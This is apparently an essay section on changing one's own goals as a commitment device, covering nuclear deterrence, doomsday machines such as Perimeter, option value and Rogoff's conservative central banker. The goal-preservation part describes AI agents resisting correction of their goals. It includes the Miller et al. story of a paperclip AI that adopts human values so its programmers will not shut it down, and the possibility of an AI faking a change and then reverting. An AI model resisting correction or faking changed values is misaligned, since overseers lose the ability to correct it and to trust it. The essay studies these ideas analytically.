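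Kroon doubts that a deterrent requires new goals. In his account, the defender imagines an attack and finds that the thought makes her angry enough to want revenge. She makes sure she has weapons she could easily use, and her rivals can see what she might do in anger. She still thinks retaliation would be stupid, and if an attack came and she stayed rational, she would not retaliate. The threat works because her rivals can't rely on her staying rational. This threat is less certain than MacIntosh's, and it requires emotions that an enemy can recognise. But if her anger passed before she retaliated, she would have every reason to hold back.

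### Whose values should judge the result?

Suppose the attack comes and the state, whose goals have been changed, retaliates. This is the worst possible result by its original values, but the best thing it could have done after the attack by its new ones. For most of the history of decision theory, theorists avoided such conflicts by assuming that preferences stay the same. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli ask which preferences an agent should consider if it expects them to change, but do not claim to settle the question.

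One argument for acting on the new values is that an agent has to choose by the preferences it has now. MacIntosh gives the example of a man who wanted his uncle's baseball cards as a child and inherits them when he no longer cares about them. He is no better off for getting them. Similarly, if the state acted on its old wish to limit the harm after an attack, it would be serving a goal it no longer has.

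One argument for the original values is that the state made the change for their sake. MacIntosh's own theory supports this, since he argues that rational agents try to bring about what they now prefer, even if they will no longer prefer it, or no longer be alive, when it happens. This is why it makes sense to buy life insurance. He also imagines a marble owner who will give five marbles only to someone who has come to hate marbles. He thinks a man who wants marbles should accept the offer, although he will be unhappy to receive them. If events can satisfy a preference after its holder has lost it, they can also frustrate it, so when the altered state retaliates, it frustrates the wish that led it to change.

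Some would object that the altered agent is a different agent, so nothing it does could serve the original one. MacIntosh gives the example of a Christ who acquires Dr Strangelove's values to deter an evil empire. He replies that people remain themselves when they change by reasoning from their earlier values, though perhaps not when someone wipes and reconditions their brain. Even if he is right, that does not show that we should judge by the later values.

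One has to predict what the state will do from its new values, but judge whether the change was wise by the values and information the state had when it made it. Retaliating after deterrence has failed is also a misfire by the original values, even if the state itself sees nothing wrong with it. An agent that is still deciding how to commit should judge a change of goals by its original values and the information it has, because it has no other values yet.

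### Why agents protect their goals

An agent whose goal has been rewritten has no reason to change it back, and it has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Bostrom calls this tendency to protect one's goals goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will often revise as it learns more.

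The argument might seem to rule out MacIntosh's proposal, but both writers allow exceptions. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its own final goals:

- **Social signalling:** others can see its goals, and will treat it better if it has different ones.
- **Social preferences:** others care which goals it has, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals:** it wants, for example, to become an agent that is motivated by compassion.
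- **Storage costs:** part of its goals is expensive to store or process, and is unlikely ever to make a difference.

Commitment is a form of signalling. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that misses out on good deals because its partners do not trust it. The agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Omohundro suggests that an agent might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and reveal this to an opponent as a threat, in a passage quoted in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020).

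Miller and colleagues ask why such an agent couldn't keep its goals and behave as if it had changed them. They answer that others may respond to the goals themselves, in which case changing them is part of the best behaviour. They expect an agent to change its goals only if doing so gives better results by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. The state in the deterrence dilemma meets all three conditions.

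Bostrom mentions a case where an agent could act differently instead of changing its goals. The agent might treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere are choosing. It could adopt an altruistic goal towards them in the hope that they will do the same. But since nobody in this case is inspecting its goals, it could get an equivalent result by leaving its goals alone and acting altruistically at each moment.

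Once an agent has changed its goals under the signalling exception, the general argument for protecting goals applies to the new ones. Judged by its new goals, the state ranks an attack without retaliation below an attack followed by retaliation. If it reverted to its old goals, it would not retaliate against a rival's attack, so it has reason to guard against reverting.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about an AI that at first wants only to make paperclips. It comes to value human welfare as well, so that its programmers will not turn it off. Later it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that would restore the old goal, and it uses considerable computing resources to look for one. The worry is reasonable, because the AI would have best served its original goals by convincing people that it had changed and then changing back. Others can see this too,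 so they will trust a change more if it looks hard to reverse.

An agent may change its goals again if it has a new strategic reason, but it will judge that change by the goals it has then. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although both changes served the goals it had when it made them.

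Under Bostrom's exception for storage costs, the altered state might eventually drop its preference, but only when the preference hardly matters. If the rival disarmed for good, the state might discard the preference to save the cost of storing something it expected never to use. It would have reason to keep the preference as long as there was a serious chance of attack.

### What the theorem on self-modification leaves out

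Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument for goal preservation into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The environment then responds with an observation.

What they call a realistic agent chooses its actions by a value function, which in slightly simplified notation is:

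Q_now(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V_now(h′, π_next) ]

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, and h′ is the history once the agent has acted and received its next observation. E is the probability-weighted average over the observations the agent thinks possible. V_now is the value of everything that happens afterwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The agent assumes that its next policy, π_next, will be in control after the action, so it predicts what its changed self would do and judges this throughout by its current utility function, u_now.

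Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with two others:

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it predicts from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Wants to |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids changes that are bad by its current goals |

One example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It could type a command that would give it a utility function that assigns the maximum score to everything. A hedonistic agent would do this. A realistic agent would see that its future self would then be worse at winning chess games, so it would leave its utility function alone.

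According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The result covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had earlier shown that some optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem applies to all optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent will also resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and want to correct it.

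The theorem appears to show that a realistic agent would never do what MacIntosh recommends. A retaliatory policy would, after an attack, choose an act that is bad by the state's original utility function. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about its next observation do not depend on how it has modified itself:

P(next observation | history with self-modifications) = P(next observation | history without them)

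They describe this as mainly a technical assumption. It allows the environment to respond to the agent's actions in the world, such as making a speech or building a missile silo, but not to the agent's utility function. In the deterrence dilemma, an attack by the rival is one of the possible observations, so its probability, p, would have to be the same whether or not the state had rewritten its goals. If an attack does harm A and retaliation does harm R, the expected harm is p(A + R) with the retaliatory goal and pA without it, so the change could never be worthwhile.

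The theorem therefore does not cover strategic goal change, and it gives no reason to think that a realistic agent would refuse to change its goals strategically. Without the assumption, the same value function can favour changing them. On the corrected version of MacIntosh's figures, a realistic state would compare 50 units of expected harm with 1 and rewrite its goals.

After an attack, however, the assumption becomes plausible again, because the state's goals can no longer influence a rival. The theorem then applies with the retaliatory ranking as the starting utility function. A realistic state will not make any change that leads it to act worse by that ranking, so it will not change back into a state that would refrain from retaliating.

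## How does a changed goal differ from a doomsday machine?

Unlike a state that changes its goals, a state that builds a machine to retaliate for it may come to regret the commitment, because it still has its original goals.

### Kahn's machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a "Doomsday Machine" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960; passage abridged in *Air Force Magazine* as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014). He supposed that for perhaps $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life, bury it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Many people at the time assumed that any nuclear war would be automatic and unlimited. Kahn wanted to show where that assumption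 led, and he did not want anyone to build the machine.

Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped found. His machine does well on most of these. It is frightening because it would kill the attacker's whole population, and inexorable because nobody has to decide to carry out the threat after an attack, when doing so has become pointless. Its rule is simple enough for any enemy to understand. In a fuller version of the passage, on QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn* page, Kahn also thought the machine would make accidents and miscalculations less likely, though he set aside coding errors.

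Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill too many people with no chance for anyone to intervene. He thought replacing the computer with a human decision-maker would not be enough, since governments would not spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world. He expected most leaders to accept a large risk of surprise attack instead, or even something close to surrender.

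The figures used for the deterrence dilemma show the force of his objection. Suppose that retaliation by the machine does 10,000 units of harm instead of 100. Even if the machine cuts the chance of attack to 1 per cent, the expected harm is 101 units, about twice the 50 expected with no deterrent. The machine would have to cut the chance of attack below about half a per cent to be worth having, even if it never went off by mistake.

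Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect any violation, at which point it would set off the device. The Soviet Union would then rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. Kahn expected the codes to conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

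### Perimeter, a machine with conditions

The nearest real counterpart to a doomsday machine is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. The Soviet Union developed it because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could respond. Perimeter would launch command rockets, which would fly over the country's missile fields and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

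Blair (1993) interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and described a November 1984 test of it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. The General Staff, the highest military body, first activated a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station could then issue a launch order if its instruments detected both a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby. In the test, a command rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka.

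The conditions guard against different mistakes. When Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, asked Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the Soviet missile forces, whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was switched on only in a crisis. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, reported another safeguard (repeated in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*). If the line to the General Staff still worked and between fifteen minutes and an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to order a counterattack.

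These conditions do not remove the danger. RAND treats a false alarm from Dead Hand as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently. Faulty sensors and a communications failure during a crisis might together satisfy the conditions even though nobody had attacked.

The main dispute about Perimeter is whether a person had to make the final decision. Blair says a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. General Korobushin told Hines that the automatic trigger existed and that nobody needed to push a button. But Viktor Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, told Hines that the Soviet Union never put it into use. He said Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

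Podvig (2006) denies in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* that Perimeter ever had an automatic response. He reproduces a 1985 memo in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. The memo is probably better evidence than the later interviews, because Belyakov wrote it at the time and is unlikely to have asked for something he knew the country already had. Edelman (2026) also concludes in *The Three-Body Problem* that Soviet planners rejected the automatic version and left the order to someone in a protected command centre, but he draws partly on Podvig's work, so his support is not fully independent.

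If a duty officer did make the final decision, that officer would have faced the deterrence dilemma of whether to retaliate when the country was already destroyed and there was nothing left to deter. The officer could have stopped a launch after a false alarm, but could also have refused to launch after a real attack. Blair describes a similar American arrangement with less machinery, under which commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

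The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. Klein (2009), in *The Soviets Really Did Have a Doomsday Machine*, quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets partly feared the Americans would find a way to disable it, but had built it mainly to restrain themselves. A leader who sees a possible attack has only minutes to respond. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. On this account, Perimeter made Soviet leaders less likely to retaliate by mistake.

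### A machine inside the head

MacIntosh considered whether the dispositions Gauthier defended might be reflexes that work like doomsday machines in people's heads. This would not fully satisfy Gauthier, who held that the agent retaliates freely and rationally. It is doubtful that behaviour produced by a reflex is the agent's act at all, because an action normally comes from what the agent wants at the time, and the reflex makes the agent's body bring about something the agent would rather avoid.

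MacIntosh also gives an argument that the retaliation is the agent's act. When the agent installed the reflex, it wanted a mechanism that would retaliate if there was an attack. If an attack came and the mechanism did nothing, the agent would not have got what it wanted. So the retaliation seems to be part of the act of installing the mechanism, which begins before the attack and ends after it.

This may make the agent responsible for the retaliation, but it does not show that the agent chose it after the attack. MacIntosh compares the agent to someone who puts a slow poison in another person's soup and changes his mind after the victim drinks it. There is no antidote, so the poisoner can only hold the victim's hand and apologise. He killed the victim freely and rationally, but he did not choose to do so after the soup was drunk.

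Gauthier could reply by redefining an action as whatever comes from a disposition that the agent rationally chose. MacIntosh argues that this standard leads to contradictory demands. Before an attack, it requires the agent to make itself unable to hold back. After the attack, for the reason Vorobej gave, it requires the agent to hold back, which the agent has already made impossible.

A changed goal avoids these difficulties. The state retaliates because it wants to at the time, so retaliation is its own act in the ordinary sense. A poisoner who had changed his goals in this way would not apologise or want an antidote.

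### Who looks for the off switch?

The table compares a fully automatic machine, such as Kahn's, with a goal that an agent has adopted as a commitment.

| | Automatic machine | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | Nobody, unless someone finds a way to disable it | The agent, at any time before it acts; others, by force or perhaps by bargaining |
| Does the agent want to stop it? | Yes, once deterrence has failed | No |
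| Can it adapt its means? | Only in ways its designers programmed | Yes |
| Does it spread to unintended cases? | It fires whenever the readings match, whatever caused them | It can influence other decisions, such as whether to disarm |
| How can others verify it? | By inspecting the machine | By observing what the agent really wants, if they can |

Kahn imagined burying his doomsday machine to protect it from the enemy, but its owner might be just as great a threat to it. If deterrence failed and there was still time, the people who knew most about the machine would have a strong reason to look for a way to turn it off. An agent with a changed goal would instead use its knowledge to keep its weapons working, and might guard them against anyone who tried to disable them.

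If the commitment misfires, a flaw in the doomsday machine gives its owner a chance to prevent pointless retaliation. An agent with a changed goal would want to retaliate, so it would try to repair the flaw. The flaw also weakens the machine as a deterrent, because a rival may expect the owner to find it in time to stop the retaliation.

Perimeter's conditions would have reduced this problem. As Blair describes the system, it could launch only after losing contact with the General Staff. The decision remained with the people best placed to stop it as long as they were alive and in contact, but by the time the system could launch, they would probably be dead. A machine can therefore be easy to stop in many of the cases where its owner would want to, but almost impossible to stop after the attack it was built to deter.

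A changed goal works better than a doomsday machine when a state could be mistaken about whether it was attacked. Kahn's machine responds to explosions, so five bombs from a third country, or five American bombs that went off by accident, would trigger it just as a Soviet strike would. A state that wants to retaliate against attackers can investigate first, and if it finds that nobody attacked, its new goal gives it no reason to launch. The machine is better when the attack is real but retaliation would serve no purpose, because its owner at least still wants to prevent the retaliation.

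A goal can also affect decisions that have little to do with the original threat. Kahn's machine does nothing until its sensors register enough explosions. But a state that would rather answer an attack than leave it unanswered has reason to keep its missiles ready at all times. It might refuse a disarmament treaty that its original values would favour, because the treaty would leave it unable to retaliate.

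A machine looks easier to verify than a changed goal, since inspectors could examine its sensors and wiring. But showing a rival how the machine works may also show the rival how to disable it. Perimeter's history also suggests that verification is difficult, since former officials who had worked on the system gave Hines incompatible accounts of its trigger even after the Cold War. The memo that Podvig reproduces recommended notifying the adversary about the proposed automated system, but a state without such a system could send the same notification. Outsiders cannot inspect a goal as they could a machine, and a state pretending to have changed its goal would make the same claims as one that had. MacIntosh's case for changing goals avoids this problem only by assuming that rivals can see what the state really wants.

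### What a changed agent can still do

An agent whose goal has changed is in some ways less dangerous than a doomsday machine, because it can still reason about what to do. Blair says that Perimeter would have launched a massive salvo without local crews taking part. A state that wanted retaliation but otherwise still disliked harm could choose a smaller strike, if that satisfied its new goal.

An agent whose goals have changed can also bargain. Suppose two governments each came to want to punish the other for building a certain weapon. They could see the danger and agree that neither would build it. Two of Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machines with conflicting codes could not make such an agreement. If either detected a violation, it would destroy the world.

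An agent who has changed goals may still respond to an offer after an attack. MacIntosh imagines a third party who cares about the victim's character. This person will not let the victim retaliate, but will retaliate on the victim's behalf if the victim comes to want no further harm. The victim should accept, because giving up the desire for retaliation is now the way to bring it about.

This deal produces a peaceful victim but does not prevent the retaliation. The changed agent bargains for what it now wants, and if it ranks retaliation above everything once attacked, no offer of money, territory or peace will persuade it to hold back. Its ability to bargain is therefore most useful before an attack, when it still prefers peace and can make concessions to keep it.

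## What does a lasting change of goals cost when circumstances change?

A state that has come to want retaliation still wants it after the danger has passed, and this continues to leave the state worse off by its original values. Whether the change was worth making depends on how long the danger lasted and how long the state survives afterward.

### A break-even example

The figures in this example are illustrative and measure harm by the state's original values. An attack does 100 units of harm. Without a commitment, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent a year, so the expected harm is 50 units a year. A state that changes its goal cuts the chance to 5 per cent, but an attack followed by retaliation does 200 units of harm. Its expected harm is therefore 10 units a year, 40 fewer than without the commitment.

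Suppose the danger lasts five years and the total gain over that time is 200. After that, the state loses 4 units a year because the goal leads it to keep weapons it does not need and refuse agreements it would otherwise sign. If the state lasts another T years, its net gain is 200 − 4T.

The state could instead adopt a policy of retaliation with a release clause that ends the commitment when the danger ends. The clause makes the threat somewhat less convincing, so the chance of attack falls only to 10 per cent. Expected harm is then 20 units a year, and the state gains 30 a year, or 150 over the five years, and loses nothing afterwards.

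The two commitments are equally good when 200 − 4T = 150, which gives T = 12.5 years.

| Years the state lasts after the danger | Total gain from changed goal | Total gain from policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 150 |
| 12.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 25 | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 95 | −180 | 150 |

After 50 years, the losses from changing the goal have cancelled out the gains, and from then on the state is worse off overall than if it had made no commitment.

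An agent that will last less than 17.5 years in all, counting the five dangerous ones, should therefore change its goal, and one that will last longer should use the policy. Few agents know how long they will last. If an agent faces the same chance of ceasing to exist every year, later losses count for less, because it may not exist to suffer them. On these figures, a yearly chance above about 6.5 per cent makes the changed goal the better choice even with no upper limit on the agent's life. A longer danger also favours the changed goal, since each extra dangerous year adds 10 units to its lead, enough to offset another two and a half years of later losses.

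The policy's advantage also depends on the clause working. It might fail to release the state when the danger ends, perhaps because nobody can agree that it has ended. If there is an even chance of this, the policy has an expected cost of 2 units a year afterwards, and the break-even point moves from 12.5 years to 25. Or rivals might give the threat less weight than the state hoped:

| Yearly chance of attack under the policy | Policy's total gain | Years until the policy overtakes the changed goal |
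|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0 |
| 10% | 150 | 12.5 |
| 15% | 100 | 25 |
| 20% | 50 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 50 |

The comparison gives the policy a slight unfair advantage, because only the policy has a release clause. A state could come to want retaliation only while a particular enemy remained a threat, and on these figures it would then do as well as a state whose policy had the same clause. But it would have to include the clause from the start, because it would not want to add one after its goal had changed.

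### The value of waiting

In the example, the state knows that the danger will last five years. If it instead expected to learn later how long the danger will last, it would have a further reason to delay changing its goals, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the idea for choices such as whether to build on wild land. Leaving the land wild this year keeps open the choice to build next year, whereas building on it is irreversible.

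Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in two periods. Let B(0, θ) be the later benefit if the land is wild in the second period and B(1, θ) the benefit if someone has built on it, where θ stands for whatever people do not yet know. Then:

Option value = E[ max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)} ] − max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }

The first term is the expected benefit of finding out θ and then choosing. The second is the expected benefit of choosing now on the best available guess. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns θ can still make the choice they would have made without it. The difference does not depend on a dislike of risk, and it is zero if waiting teaches them nothing that could change their choice.

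A change of goals has the same structure. A state with a policy can still change its goal next year, but once it has changed its goal, it will not want to change it back. Suppose the state in the example will last 45 years. The danger is equally likely to end after five years or to last all 45, and the state will learn which after one year.

| | Danger ends after 5 years | Danger lasts 45 years | Expected gain |
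|---|---|---|---|
| Change goal now | 40 | 1,800 | 920 |
| Keep the policy throughout | 150 | 1,350 | 750 |
| Keep the policy for a year, then decide | 150 | 1,790 | 970 |

Waiting a year is better than keeping the policy for good by 220 units, while changing the goal now is better by only 170, so the state should wait. A state that overlooked the option of waiting would wrongly change its goal now. It would do so whenever it thought the danger had more than about a 20 per cent chance of lasting. Once it takes waiting into account, it should change immediately only if that chance is above about 92 per cent.

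The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, applies the same stricter test to clearing a forest. Clearing has to be better than waiting to see what the forest is worth, not just better than preserving it for ever. The chapter adds that waiting can itself do irreversible damage, as when governments delay acting on global warming.

The same is true of deterrence, where a state that waits may be attacked in the meantime. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the general test that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the example, the state loses little by waiting because the policy protects it nearly as well as the new goal would. Without that policy, a state that waited would gain nothing in the first year, and would end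 up with 0 instead of 40 if the danger was short, or 1,760 instead of 1,800 if it was long. It should then change its goal at once, despite the uncertainty.

*Commitment as Irreversible Investment* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1992) applies this reasoning to commitments by governments. In one example, a bank regulator can promise never to rescue failing banks. In good times, refusing rescues is worth 6.2 to the regulator and allowing them is worth 4.2. In a crisis, refusing is worth 0, because it could cause a panic, and allowing them is still worth 4.2. The first of two periods is good, and the second is equally likely to be good or a crisis. Over both periods, a regulator who promises now can expect 9.3, and one who never promises can expect 8.4. A regulator who allows rescues now and decides in the second period whether to promise can expect 9.4.

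Their "bad news principle" is that the choice between committing now and waiting depends on how much the regulator would regret the promise in a crisis, not on how well it would work if times stayed good, because a regulator who waits can still make the promise then. The same applies to the state in the example. If the danger lasts, the changed goal beats a permanent policy by 450 units, but this doesn't affect whether the state should change its goal now or in a year. That choice depends only on the odds that the danger lasts, the 10 units the state would lose by waiting if it does, and the 110 it would save by waiting if it doesn't.

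Option value tends to rise with uncertainty, and Ritter and Haubrich (1996), in *Commitment as Investment Under Uncertainty*, found that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping one's discretion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but that it may not do so for people who strongly dislike changes in their consumption over time.

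### Rogoff's conservative banker

The closest formal comparison between a changed goal and a conditional policy comes from monetary economics. Governments are tempted to create more inflation than people expect, because surprise inflation raises output for a while. People anticipate this when they negotiate wage contracts, so the economy ends up with excess inflation, called an inflation bias, and no extra output. The government would do better if it could commit to low inflation, but once people have signed their contracts, it has a reason to inflate anyway.

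Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by handing the decision to a "conservative" central banker, someone who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. The banker needs no rule or promise, since she keeps inflation low because she wants to. A simple version of the model measures society's loss as:

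L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²], with y = π − πᵉ + ε

π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. Output, y, is measured from its natural level, and k is how far above that level society wants it to be, perhaps because taxes discourage work. λ is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation. The last term, ε, is a random shock to output that averages zero. The public signs its contracts before the shock arrives, and the bank sets inflation after seeing it.

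Suppose the banker gives output the weight λ′ instead of λ. By the time she acts, πᵉ is fixed, so she minimises ½[π² + λ′(π − πᵉ + ε − k)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

π = λ′/(1 + λ′) × (πᵉ + k − ε)

People know her preferences and can work this out. Since they expect the shock to be zero on average, they expect πᵉ = λ′k. Putting this back into the equation gives:

π = λ′k − λ′/(1 + λ′) × ε, and y = ε/(1 + λ′)

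The first part of π is the inflation bias, which raises output by nothing because everyone expects it. The second part is useful, since the banker offsets some of each shock by allowing more inflation in a slump and less in a boom. A banker with a smaller λ′ produces less bias, but she also does less about shocks. Judged by society's own weight λ, the expected loss is:

E[L] = ½[λ′²k² + λk² + σ²(λ′² + λ)/(1 + λ′)²]

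where σ² is the variance of the shocks. A government that keeps its own preferences and decides as it goes along, which economists call discretion, corresponds to λ′ = λ.

The government might instead bind itself to a rule that responds to shocks: π = −λ/(1 + λ) × ε. This offsets shocks exactly as discretion does, but inflation averages zero and people expect zero, so there is no bias. With λ, k and σ² all equal to 1, the expected losses are:

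| | Inflation bias | Output below the level society wants | Shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion (λ′ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (λ′ = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Moderately conservative banker (λ′ = 0.3) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Rule that responds to shocks | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A banker who cares only about inflation does better than discretion, but she lets every shock hit output in full. Giving her a small weight on output, λ′, considerably reduces the loss from shocks and adds very little loss from bias, which grows with the square of λ′. With these figures, the best λ′ is about 0.31. This illustrates Rogoff's main result, that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. It also supports MacIntosh's advice that an agent considering a change of goals should make the change as small as the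 situation allows.

The ideal rule does best because it responds to circumstances. A fixed rule of zero inflation would give the same results as the banker who cares only about inflation, with a loss of 1.00. Haubrich and Ritter connect this with option value, the value of being able to wait before committing. A government that can commit to the ideal rule has no reason to wait, because it will never regret the commitment, but one that can commit only to zero inflation will sometimes regret it and so may gain by waiting.

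They calculated how much this matters using figures loosely based on American unemployment since 1948. If the government had to choose permanently between zero inflation and discretion, it should choose zero inflation in all 41 situations they considered. But if it could use discretion now and commit later, it should wait in the 22 situations where unemployment was unusually high or low. With eight decisions a year, the chance of going a whole year without committing was under 1 per cent, though this assumes that each shock is independent of the last, which they admit is unrealistic for unemployment.

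### When the banker's circumstances change

Suppose a reform removes the distortions that made society want extra output, so that k falls to zero and the reason for appointing the banker disappears. Discretion then produces no inflation bias, and its expected loss is 0.25. The expected loss is about 0.32 under the moderate banker, because she still responds too little to shocks, and 0.50 under the banker who cares only about inflation. The rule adds no loss compared with discretion, since it now requires what the government would choose anyway.

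This matches the break-even example. The moderate banker reduces society's loss by about 0.38 in each period when there is a bias to correct and raises it by about 0.07 in each period when there is not, so the gain from one period with a bias offsets the losses from about five periods without one. For the banker who cares only about inflation, the ratio is one to one.

Shocks may also become larger. If their variance rises from 1 to 2, the banker who cares only about inflation is no better than discretion, and above 2 she is worse. The moderate banker remains better than discretion until the variance is about 6.3. The rule is better than discretion whenever k is above zero, because it handles shocks just as well and has no bias.

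Real economies do not clearly show the loss of output stability that Rogoff predicted. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, point out that if countries faced similar shocks and their central banks differed only in how much they disliked inflation, countries with steadier inflation should have less steady output. But between 1960 and 1992, industrial countries with steadier inflation tended to have steadier output growth, although the relationship was not statistically significant without Greece. Debelle and Fischer suspect that some countries had smaller shocks and better policymakers. They also found that output losses in recessions were larger on average where central banks were more independent, which is closer to what Rogoff's model predicts.

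In theory, society should sometimes want a banker with different preferences even when it has other ways to control her. Herrendorf and Lockwood show this in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, where workers and firms learn something about the coming shock before they sign their contracts, so the inflation bias varies with what they have learned. If inflation targets and contracts for the banker cannot remove all of this variation, a conservative banker is worth having as well.

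### Overriding the banker

Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government appoint a conservative central banker but keep the power to override her at some loss to itself. Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that the government leaves the banker alone in normal times but, after a large shock, threatens to step in unless she responds to it.

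The figures above show roughly when the government would override the banker. Take the banker with λ′ = 0.3 and keep expected inflation at 0.3. If the government lets her decide, instead of setting the inflation rate it would now prefer, society loses about 0.07 × (1.3 − ε)². If overriding her causes a loss of 0.8, the government would do so in a slump with ε below about −2, or in an extraordinary boom with ε above about 4.6. The banker can work this out too, so in a severe slump she allows just enough extra inflation that the government gains nothing by overriding her, and it never does. People would then expect slightly more inflation, which this calculation ignores.

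The penalty for overriding the banker must be neither too small nor too large. If there were no penalty, the government would override her every time, people would expect this, and the full inflation bias would return. If the penalty were so large that the government never overrode her, the result would be the same as with Rogoff's banker, who does too little about large shocks. Lohmann showed that a government able to choose both the banker's preferences and the penalty for overriding her can do better than with a conservative banker alone.

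Mihov and Sibert give real examples of such powers. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They doubt that anyone can define such circumstances precisely, and warn that a government might use the power for its own convenience.

Their own suggestion is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to raise output, but when they are new they may hide this by voting for zero inflation too, so that people will expect less inflation later. Hiding it is worthwhile when shocks are small but often not when they are large, so the committee tends to respond to shocks when a response matters most, without anyone having to declare an emergency.

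### Where the comparison breaks down

Rogoff's government keeps its own preferences and appoints a banker who already has different ones. It can judge her results by its original values and dismiss her if the reason for appointing her disappears. An agent that rewrites its own goals takes both roles, so after the change nobody is left to judge the results by the original values or undo the change. Lohmann's override would not help such an agent, because the agent would no longer want to use it. Before the change, the agent could give the override to an outsider who shared its original values, but afterward it would have reason to resist the outsider. The banker's losses in the table therefore probably understate the losses a lasting change of goals can cause.

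The table also makes the policy look better than it would be in practice. The ideal rule assumes that the government can describe every shock in advance and that the public can check whether it has responded as promised. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argue that this is realistic only for shocks that happen often. Nobody fully understood the oil shocks of the 1970s at the time. After the stock market crash of October 1987, economists broadly agreed on how central banks should respond at first, but not on how much of the extra money to leave in the system once prices had settled. If a rule is too complicated to check, people may suspect the government of using it to hide discretionary decisions.

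Suppose a written rule recognises only some shocks, responds correctly to those and does nothing about the rest. With the same figures as before, its expected loss is 1 − 0.25s, where s is the share of shocks it covers. This is lower than the moderate banker's expected loss of 0.87 only if the rule covers more than about 53 per cent of shocks. If it covers fewer, society does better with a banker whose preferences are somewhat wrong but who can respond to a shock that nobody foresaw.

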